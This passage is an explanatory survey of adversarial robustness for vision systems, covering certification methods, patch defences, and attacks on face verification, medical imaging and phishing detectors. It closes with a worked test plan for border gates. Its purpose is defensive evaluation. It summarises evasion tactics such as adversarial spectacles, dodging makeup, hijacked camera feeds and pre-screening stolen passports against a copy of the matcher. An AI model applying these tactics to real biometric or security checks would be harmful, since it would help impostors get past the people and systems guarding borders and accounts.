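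These methods also take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on an A100 GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes two minutes and certifying the full test set takes 14 days.

Later work keeps the same basic design. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses diffusion models as denoisers, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) acknowledges that smoothing can still certify only small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The most robust adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept 87.28% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the best certified figure in the table is 65.5%. This 22-point gap shows how much accuracy a buyer currently gives up for a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how loose the proofs are, because the models are different.

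### Following every permitted input through the network

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, and its guarantees have a small chance of being wrong. A verifier instead uses the network's weights to calculate bounds on its output across all permitted inputs. Two neurons are enough to show how this method, called bound propagation, works.

Let t be the change to one pixel value as a fraction of ε, so that t lies between −1 and 1. The neurons are h₁ = max(0, t) and h₂ = max(0, t + 0.5), and the correct class leads its rival by

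m = 0.6 + h₁ − h₂.

The smallest value of m is 0.1, so no permitted change alters the answer. The verifier has to prove that m stays positive, and it can try three methods of increasing precision:

- Interval bounds record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1.5, so m is at least 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. The proof fails because it allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.5 together, which no single t can produce.
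- Linear bounds, the idea behind CROWN, keep track of how each neuron depends on t. The line 0.75(t + 1) is never below h₂, and the line a·t is never above h₁ for any slope a from 0 to 1. With a = 1, the bound on m is −0.4. With a = 0.75, the terms in t cancel and the bound improves to −0.15, which is still not enough.
- Branch and bound splits the problem where a neuron switches on. For t ≥ 0, h₁ = t and h₂ = t + 0.5, so m is exactly 0.1. For t ≤ 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5(t + 1), so m is at least 0.1. Both halves are positive, which completes the proof.

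A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, and β-CROWN builds the splits into the bound calculation. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound on a network like this either proves the property or finds a counterexample, so researchers call it complete verification. But every split can double the number of cases. Forty neurons that could each be on or off give about a trillion combinations, so a verifier needs tight bounds to rule out most of them early.

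Training a network for tight bounds can make the proofs easier, but it can also restrict what the network learns. Cohen and colleagues report that one such method regularised networks so heavily that many of their filters shrank to zero.

#### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows which problems researchers now want verifiers to solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and ranks α,β-CROWN first. The table gives some of the 2026 image benchmarks and their average time limit per problem.

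| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1.7 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 1.7 minutes |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 1.7 minutes |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | 20 minutes |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and a verifier may run out of time on any of them. VGG-16 is much larger than the other networks, but it appears in only 18 problems. The CIFAR-100 networks are roughly a hundred times smaller than the largest network Bartoldson and colleagues used to study adversarial training. The transformers are over a thousand times smaller than the one Carlini and colleagues certified by smoothing.

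It makes sense to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. SuperSimple, an entry intended as a baseline, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ limits

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, but many attackers work under an ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The CIFAR-10 results above stop at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, where the best certified accuracy is 46.6%.

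*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the certified ℓ∞ radius as the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of pixel values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Certifying the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.09. Even if the model gave 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, reaching that radius would require noise with a standard deviation 1.6 times the full pixel range.

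Other kinds of noise don't offer a way out, according to several theorems that make different assumptions:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. For any ℓp norm with p > 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
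- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require its guarantee to hold for every base classifier. For ℓ∞, the variance at 99% of the pixels then has to grow in proportion to d · ε², for a given gap between the top two scores.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) covers methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. None of them can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d.

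These results restrict what anyone can prove from the votes alone, but they don't show that the networks themselves are vulnerable. A method can avoid these restrictions by using more information about the network. Bound propagation uses the network's weights, and it works well with an ℓ∞ limit because that limit gives each pixel its own interval.

Resolution also matters less than the formulas suggest because larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If an image doubles in width and height, averaging each 2 × 2 block halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding more of the picture. The ℓ2 radius can then double too, which cancels the doubling of √d. Enlarging a picture therefore need not reduce its certified ℓ∞ radius, though that radius may already have been too small.

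A similar caution applies to the ℓ2 limit that *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites from Wu and colleagues for continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, that radius is close to σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ and doesn't shrink as d grows unless σ does.

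### Certificates against patches

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a norm limit is of little use against it. *PatchCleanser* uses the fact that the patch has to fit in one place. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is, and proceeds in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify every result. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
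2. If they disagree, take each minority answer in turn. Keep the mask that produced it, add every possible second mask, and classify again. Return the minority answer if all the new answers agree with it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first-round mask hides the patch, and the classifier answers correctly under that mask, so the first round can't end in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. A wrong minority answer fails the second round because the classifier gives the right answer when a second mask hides the patch. A right minority answer passes because, once the first mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the right answer wherever the second mask is placed.

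The amount of computation depends on the number of masks. If a mask moves s pixels at a time, it must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch up to p pixels wide. On a 224 × 224 image, a square patch with 2% of the pixels is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, s is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. The model then classifies an image 36 times if the first-round predictions agree, and up to 1,296 times if they don't. Using fewer masks would save time, but each would have to be larger and would hide more of the object.

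*PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch of this size anywhere in the image. Earlier certified patch defences had at most about 55% clean accuracy because they relied on networks that process only small parts of the image at a time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called *PatchCleanser* the best certified patch defence for classifiers that give one label, and extended it to classifiers that give several. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation required, and can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image.

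*PatchCleanser* can also be adapted to other shapes or to several patches, but the defender still has to set their largest size in advance.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. The slight rotations and shifts that Sharif and colleagues measured changed images by an ℓ2 distance about 16 times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. Someone who expects a tilted camera needs a proof that covers rotations, or at least a test on rotated images.

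A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A smoothed classifier can have a large certified radius around a wrong label, and then no perturbation within that radius will correct it. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because the test images have known labels, but a deployed system sees images without labels. *PatchCleanser* states that its certified accuracy estimates robustness in use and doesn't guarantee the answer for an individual new image. If a perturbation within the radius turns the object into something else, the certificate guarantees that the model will keep the old label.

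Finally, a coding error can make a certificate wrong even when the proof is correct. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so the team has to halve each certified radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Without this step, every reported radius would be twice what the proof supports.

Rounding causes subtler errors because most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on limited-precision numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to respect the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's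 proof.

Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, can do so when sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. Vibecheck, the verifier that finished second, was built in two months with an AI coding agent. Its high place is evidence that it usually answers correctly, since a wrong answer lost 150 points and a right one earned 10, but it could still contain errors. Anyone relying on a certificate should run a second, independently written verifier and attack the model within the certified radius. A single valid adversarial example within that radius would show that a deterministic proof is wrong. For smoothing, the tester also has to allow for the 0.1% error rate and use enough noisy copies to confirm that the majority has changed.

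## Judging a security-critical vision system

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy describe a model that receives an image and returns an answer. A working system also has a camera, software that prepares the image, sometimes a tracker, a rule that turns scores into an action, and people who handle doubtful cases. Real attackers have to get past the whole system, as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out, but they don't have to keep their changes invisible. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that they may also have methods other than adversarial examples.

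### From the camera to the reviewer

A camera blurs fine patterns, which weakens many attacks, but it can also record things that people at the scene would miss. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that mislead a system that reads road signs only when headlights shine on them at night, so an inspector who comes during the day finds nothing wrong. Adding a second sensor doesn't always help, since their survey also includes a patch that hides pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at once.

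Resizing an image can average a perturbation away, but the simplest method keeps some pixels and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 2,240 to 224 pixels on each side this way keeps one pixel in 100. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can alter mainly the pixels that are kept, so that a person who opens the full-size file sees one picture and the model receives another. Averaging over all the pixels largely prevents this attack.

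The rule for combining frames into a decision can matter more than the model. Suppose a door camera records 20 frames and an attack works on each with a 10% chance, independently of the others. If one matching frame opens the door, the attacker gets in 88% of the time, but if 15 frames have to match, the attacker practically never gets in. Real frames aren't independent, so a tester has to measure the rule on real sequences.

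Human review helps only with the cases that reach a person in time. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a security company's detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the sites of known brands. It blocks close imitations, passes pages that look very different, and queues those in between for staff. Queued pages stay visible to users, so a phisher only has to make the imitation slightly worse to reach them. Draganovic and colleagues showed some of these pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as phishing. A test of the detector alone would count both kinds as equal failures. According to Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), most earlier robustness tests of phishing detectors covered only individual networks.

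For a door with a check for fakes, a face matcher and a guard, the attacker's overall success rate is

P(passes the check) × P(matches, given that it passed) × P(guard misses it, given both).

Multiplying success rates of 20%, 30% and 50% gives 3%, but this is valid only if each rate after the first is measured on attacks that succeeded at the earlier stages. If the only patterns that pass the check are too faint to fool the matcher, the true rate is close to zero, even though attacks might often succeed when the check and the matcher are tested separately.

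### Face verification

A face verifier turns a live image and a reference photograph into vectors and accepts the person if the similarity between the vectors exceeds a threshold. Its false match rate is the share of strangers it accepts, normally measured with people who are not trying to deceive it.

The false match rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed. Suppose strangers' similarity scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.372 accepts one stranger in 10,000. If an accessory raises an attacker's score by 0.2, the acceptance rate becomes 4.3%, about 430 times as high. Raising the threshold to 0.475 makes false matches 100 times rarer but successful attacks only about 15 times rarer, and it turns away more genuine users.

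For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames, designed using full knowledge of two face recognisers, and photographed people wearing them. One recogniser misidentified one wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images, or 48% when a match also had to exceed a confidence threshold. Three people each tried to impersonate a different target on each recogniser. In two of these six pairings, the threshold reduced the success rate from 16% to zero, but in two others the rate stayed at 100%. These systems matched each face to one of 10 or 143 people, which is easier to exploit than a comparison with one chosen photograph, and modern matchers are much better. The results still show that a threshold can block some impersonations without affecting others.

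Makeup can hide a person's identity from a face recogniser. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta et al., 2021), volunteers wore ordinary cosmetics applied in a computed pattern. The recogniser identified them in 1.22% of video frames, compared with 33.73% when they wore random makeup and 47.57% when they wore none. This is a serious problem for a camera that looks for wanted people, but less so for a passport gate, which sends anyone it fails to recognise to an officer.

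Liveness checks are designed to detect photographs, screens and masks, not a living person wearing patterned glasses. Requiring travellers to remove their glasses may work better against this attack. A liveness network can also be attacked itself, like the detectors of adversarial inputs described earlier. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, defines how to count accepted fakes but sets no pass level.

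An attacker can also bypass the camera or corrupt the reference photograph. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two people in China who used phones with hijacked cameras to feed prepared videos into the face login of a government tax system. They then issued false invoices and collected about $77 million. In 2014, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni showed that a passport photograph blended from two faces can match both people. A robust matcher stops neither attack. Preventing the first requires proof that the image came from the camera, and preventing the second requires taking the photograph at the passport office.

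### Medical imaging

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson et al., 2018) identifies possible attackers who already handle the images and have money at stake. A clinic could alter scans to justify a procedure that an insurer pays for, and a company could do so to improve the result of a drug trial. The paper presents these as plausible motives and reports no actual cases. In its tests, white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of three models, for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, from roughly 90% to zero.

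Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that medical imaging models can be more vulnerable to attack than models for everyday photographs, but that simple detectors caught the perturbed images. When comparing an attacked image with a clean one, the detectors rated the attacked image as more suspicious over 98% of the time. That result is little evidence that they would catch an attacker who optimizes the perturbation to fool both the model and the detector.

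Some alterations to medical images change the diagnosis that people would make, as well as the model's. Zhou and colleagues (2021) used a generative model to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms. Of the images the diagnosis model had first classified correctly, it got 69.1% wrong after they were altered. Five breast radiologists looked for the altered images and spotted between 29% and 71% of them. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues added tumours to lung scans and removed real ones. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and declared 94% of the patients with removed tumours healthy. After the radiologists were warned, added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time and removed tumours 87% of the time.

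Mirsky and colleagues also intercepted scans on a real hospital's network, with its permission. A digital signature applied by the scanner would expose such tampering, but it would not stop a dishonest clinic that controls the scanner. An insurer worried about billing fraud therefore needs another check, such as repeating the scans elsewhere for a random sample of expensive claims.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

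Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from three industry case studies and a review of recent papers that research has moved away from practice. They could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *SpacePhish* (2022) notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and someone who can get past a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to set up PGD.

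*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detectors, because outsiders have neither the weights nor a way to submit queries. Outsiders can get both for many vision systems, because anyone can buy a phone or a car that contains one, and a face matcher sold to 50 airports exists in at least 50 copies.

Attackers do evade deployed systems. Draganovic and colleagues cite a security company that counted over 9,000 evasions by phishing sites in one month. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. These cases fit the claim about gradients, since simple methods would explain them, but they don't support the further conclusion that evasion is a purely academic concern.

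Incident records can prove that a type of attack happened, but they can't give its success rate because nobody counts the attempts. They also miss unnoticed evasions. Investigators can rarely tell from a logged image how it was computed, and a transfer attack needs only one submission, so it looks like any other upload. Some records also describe staged tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the ATLAS case studies and found that academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously.

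Surveys give limited evidence of how common such incidents are. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded that they are less common than ordinary security incidents, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that they are more common than many practitioners realise. Talluri reviewed nine sources and found no field study that tracked attacks on systems in use, so nobody has a reliable rate.

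It makes sense for a tester to try attacks that take little effort first, then gradient attacks where an attacker has much to gain and could obtain the model or a similar one. Most of the evidence for the claim dates from before AI agents could carry out some of these attacks, so the need for expertise may not protect systems for much longer.

### What the law and the standards require

None of the three documents that come up most often in this field sets a level of robustness that a tester could check. Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it is binding and names adversarial examples. As published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It places adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires measures against them "where appropriate". Providers have to declare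 their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. The article leaves methods of measurement to future benchmarks.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and notes that the new dates apply even if the standards aren't ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider that follows a published standard will have a presumption of conformity. Any numerical threshold will probably be in one of those standards.

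Article 15 may not apply to some face systems. The list in Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the Act's Annex III, excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The border-control passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes a similar exception for verifying travel documents. A gate that compares a traveller with a passport photograph may therefore fall outside the high-risk class, but it probably falls inside if it also searches a list of wanted people.

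In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects and want the coming standards to bring the legal terms closer to the ones researchers use. Until then, compliance may require only paperwork. For example, the checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* has a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports exist, which a model with 5% robust accuracy could satisfy.

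The other two documents are voluntary. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. It helps in writing a threat model that others will understand. ATLAS lists attackers' techniques with case studies, which helps testers avoid overlooking one. Its newer entries cover attacks involving AI agents, according to Talluri.

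### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time against software that sorts a photo album by subject. If someone perturbed all 10,000 pictures in the album, 100 would end up under the wrong heading. The attacker would gain nothing, and the owner could correct the errors in just over eight minutes, at five seconds each.

At a border gate, a successful attack lets someone in on another person's passport. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and failure means arrest, attackers can expect 99 arrests for each success. With the same odds but no consequences for failure, an attacker who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting in.

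The 1% could also mean that the attack always works for one in 100 pairings of attacker and passport and never for the rest. A smuggler with a copy of the matcher could then try 300 stolen passports at home, find about three that work, and send people only with those, so the success rate at the gate would be close to 100%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a test report gives only an average.

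### A worked assessment of a border gate

The system here is a row of automatic gates that 20,000 travellers use each day. A gate photographs the traveller, checks for liveness, compares the face with the photograph in the passport's chip, and opens if the similarity is high enough. Otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer. All the values are illustrative.

The attacker holds another person's genuine passport and wants to get through the gate. They have practised on a copy of the software, can wear makeup, accessories or a mask, and get one attempt per visit. They can't reach the gate's network, which needs a separate, ordinary security test. Certified radii are of little use here because makeup changes the image far more than any radius covers.

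| Order | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 genuine travellers, and 100,000 comparisons of unaltered faces with other people's passports | At most 3% of travellers rejected; at most four false matches |
| 2 | Photographs, screens and masks, with 300 visits for each type | The gate never opens |
| 3 | White-box attack in software on the matcher and liveness check together, limited to areas that makeup and accessories can cover | None; the attack has to work on a model known to be weak, and its best patterns go on to tests 4 and 5 |
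| 4 | 300 random pairs of attacker and passport at a real gate | The gate never opens |
| 5 | The 30 pairs with the highest scores among 3,000 tried in software, at a real gate | The gate never opens |
| 6 | 30 test attackers whom the gate has rejected, sent to officers on normal shifts without warning | The officers stop all 30 |

The easy attacks come early because real attackers favour them and because a gate that opens for a photograph has already failed and needs no further testing. The software attack in test 3 should follow the reviewer's checklist given earlier.

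Passing the tests still leaves some risk. If all 300 attempts with random pairs fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of such pairs would succeed. If all 30 attempts fail in a smaller test, we can be confident only that the rate is below 10%. If 50 attackers a year use random passports, the results are compatible with up to one admission every two years through the gates and up to five a year through the officers. If the attackers first use the software to choose their passports, the limit for the gates also rises to five a year. The true numbers may be far lower, but these limits show that the officers should be tested next. At a 3% rejection rate, officers see 600 rejected travellers a day, or about 4,400 for each attacker, so they could easily stop looking closely. The tests also leave out blended passport photographs and lookalikes. The authority has to accept those risks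 or address them when it issues passports.

The operator should repeat the assessment after any change to the matcher, liveness software, camera, lighting or image preparation. A published attack on a similar matcher is a reason to repeat tests 3 to 5, and catching an attacker at the gate is a reason to add the attacker's method to test 2. The operator should also investigate any unexplained rise in rejections, since someone may be probing the gates. If the tester saved every similarity score, changing the threshold only requires recalculating tests 1, 2, 4 and 5. A significant design change after the Act's application date also brings an older gate in the high-risk class under Article 15.
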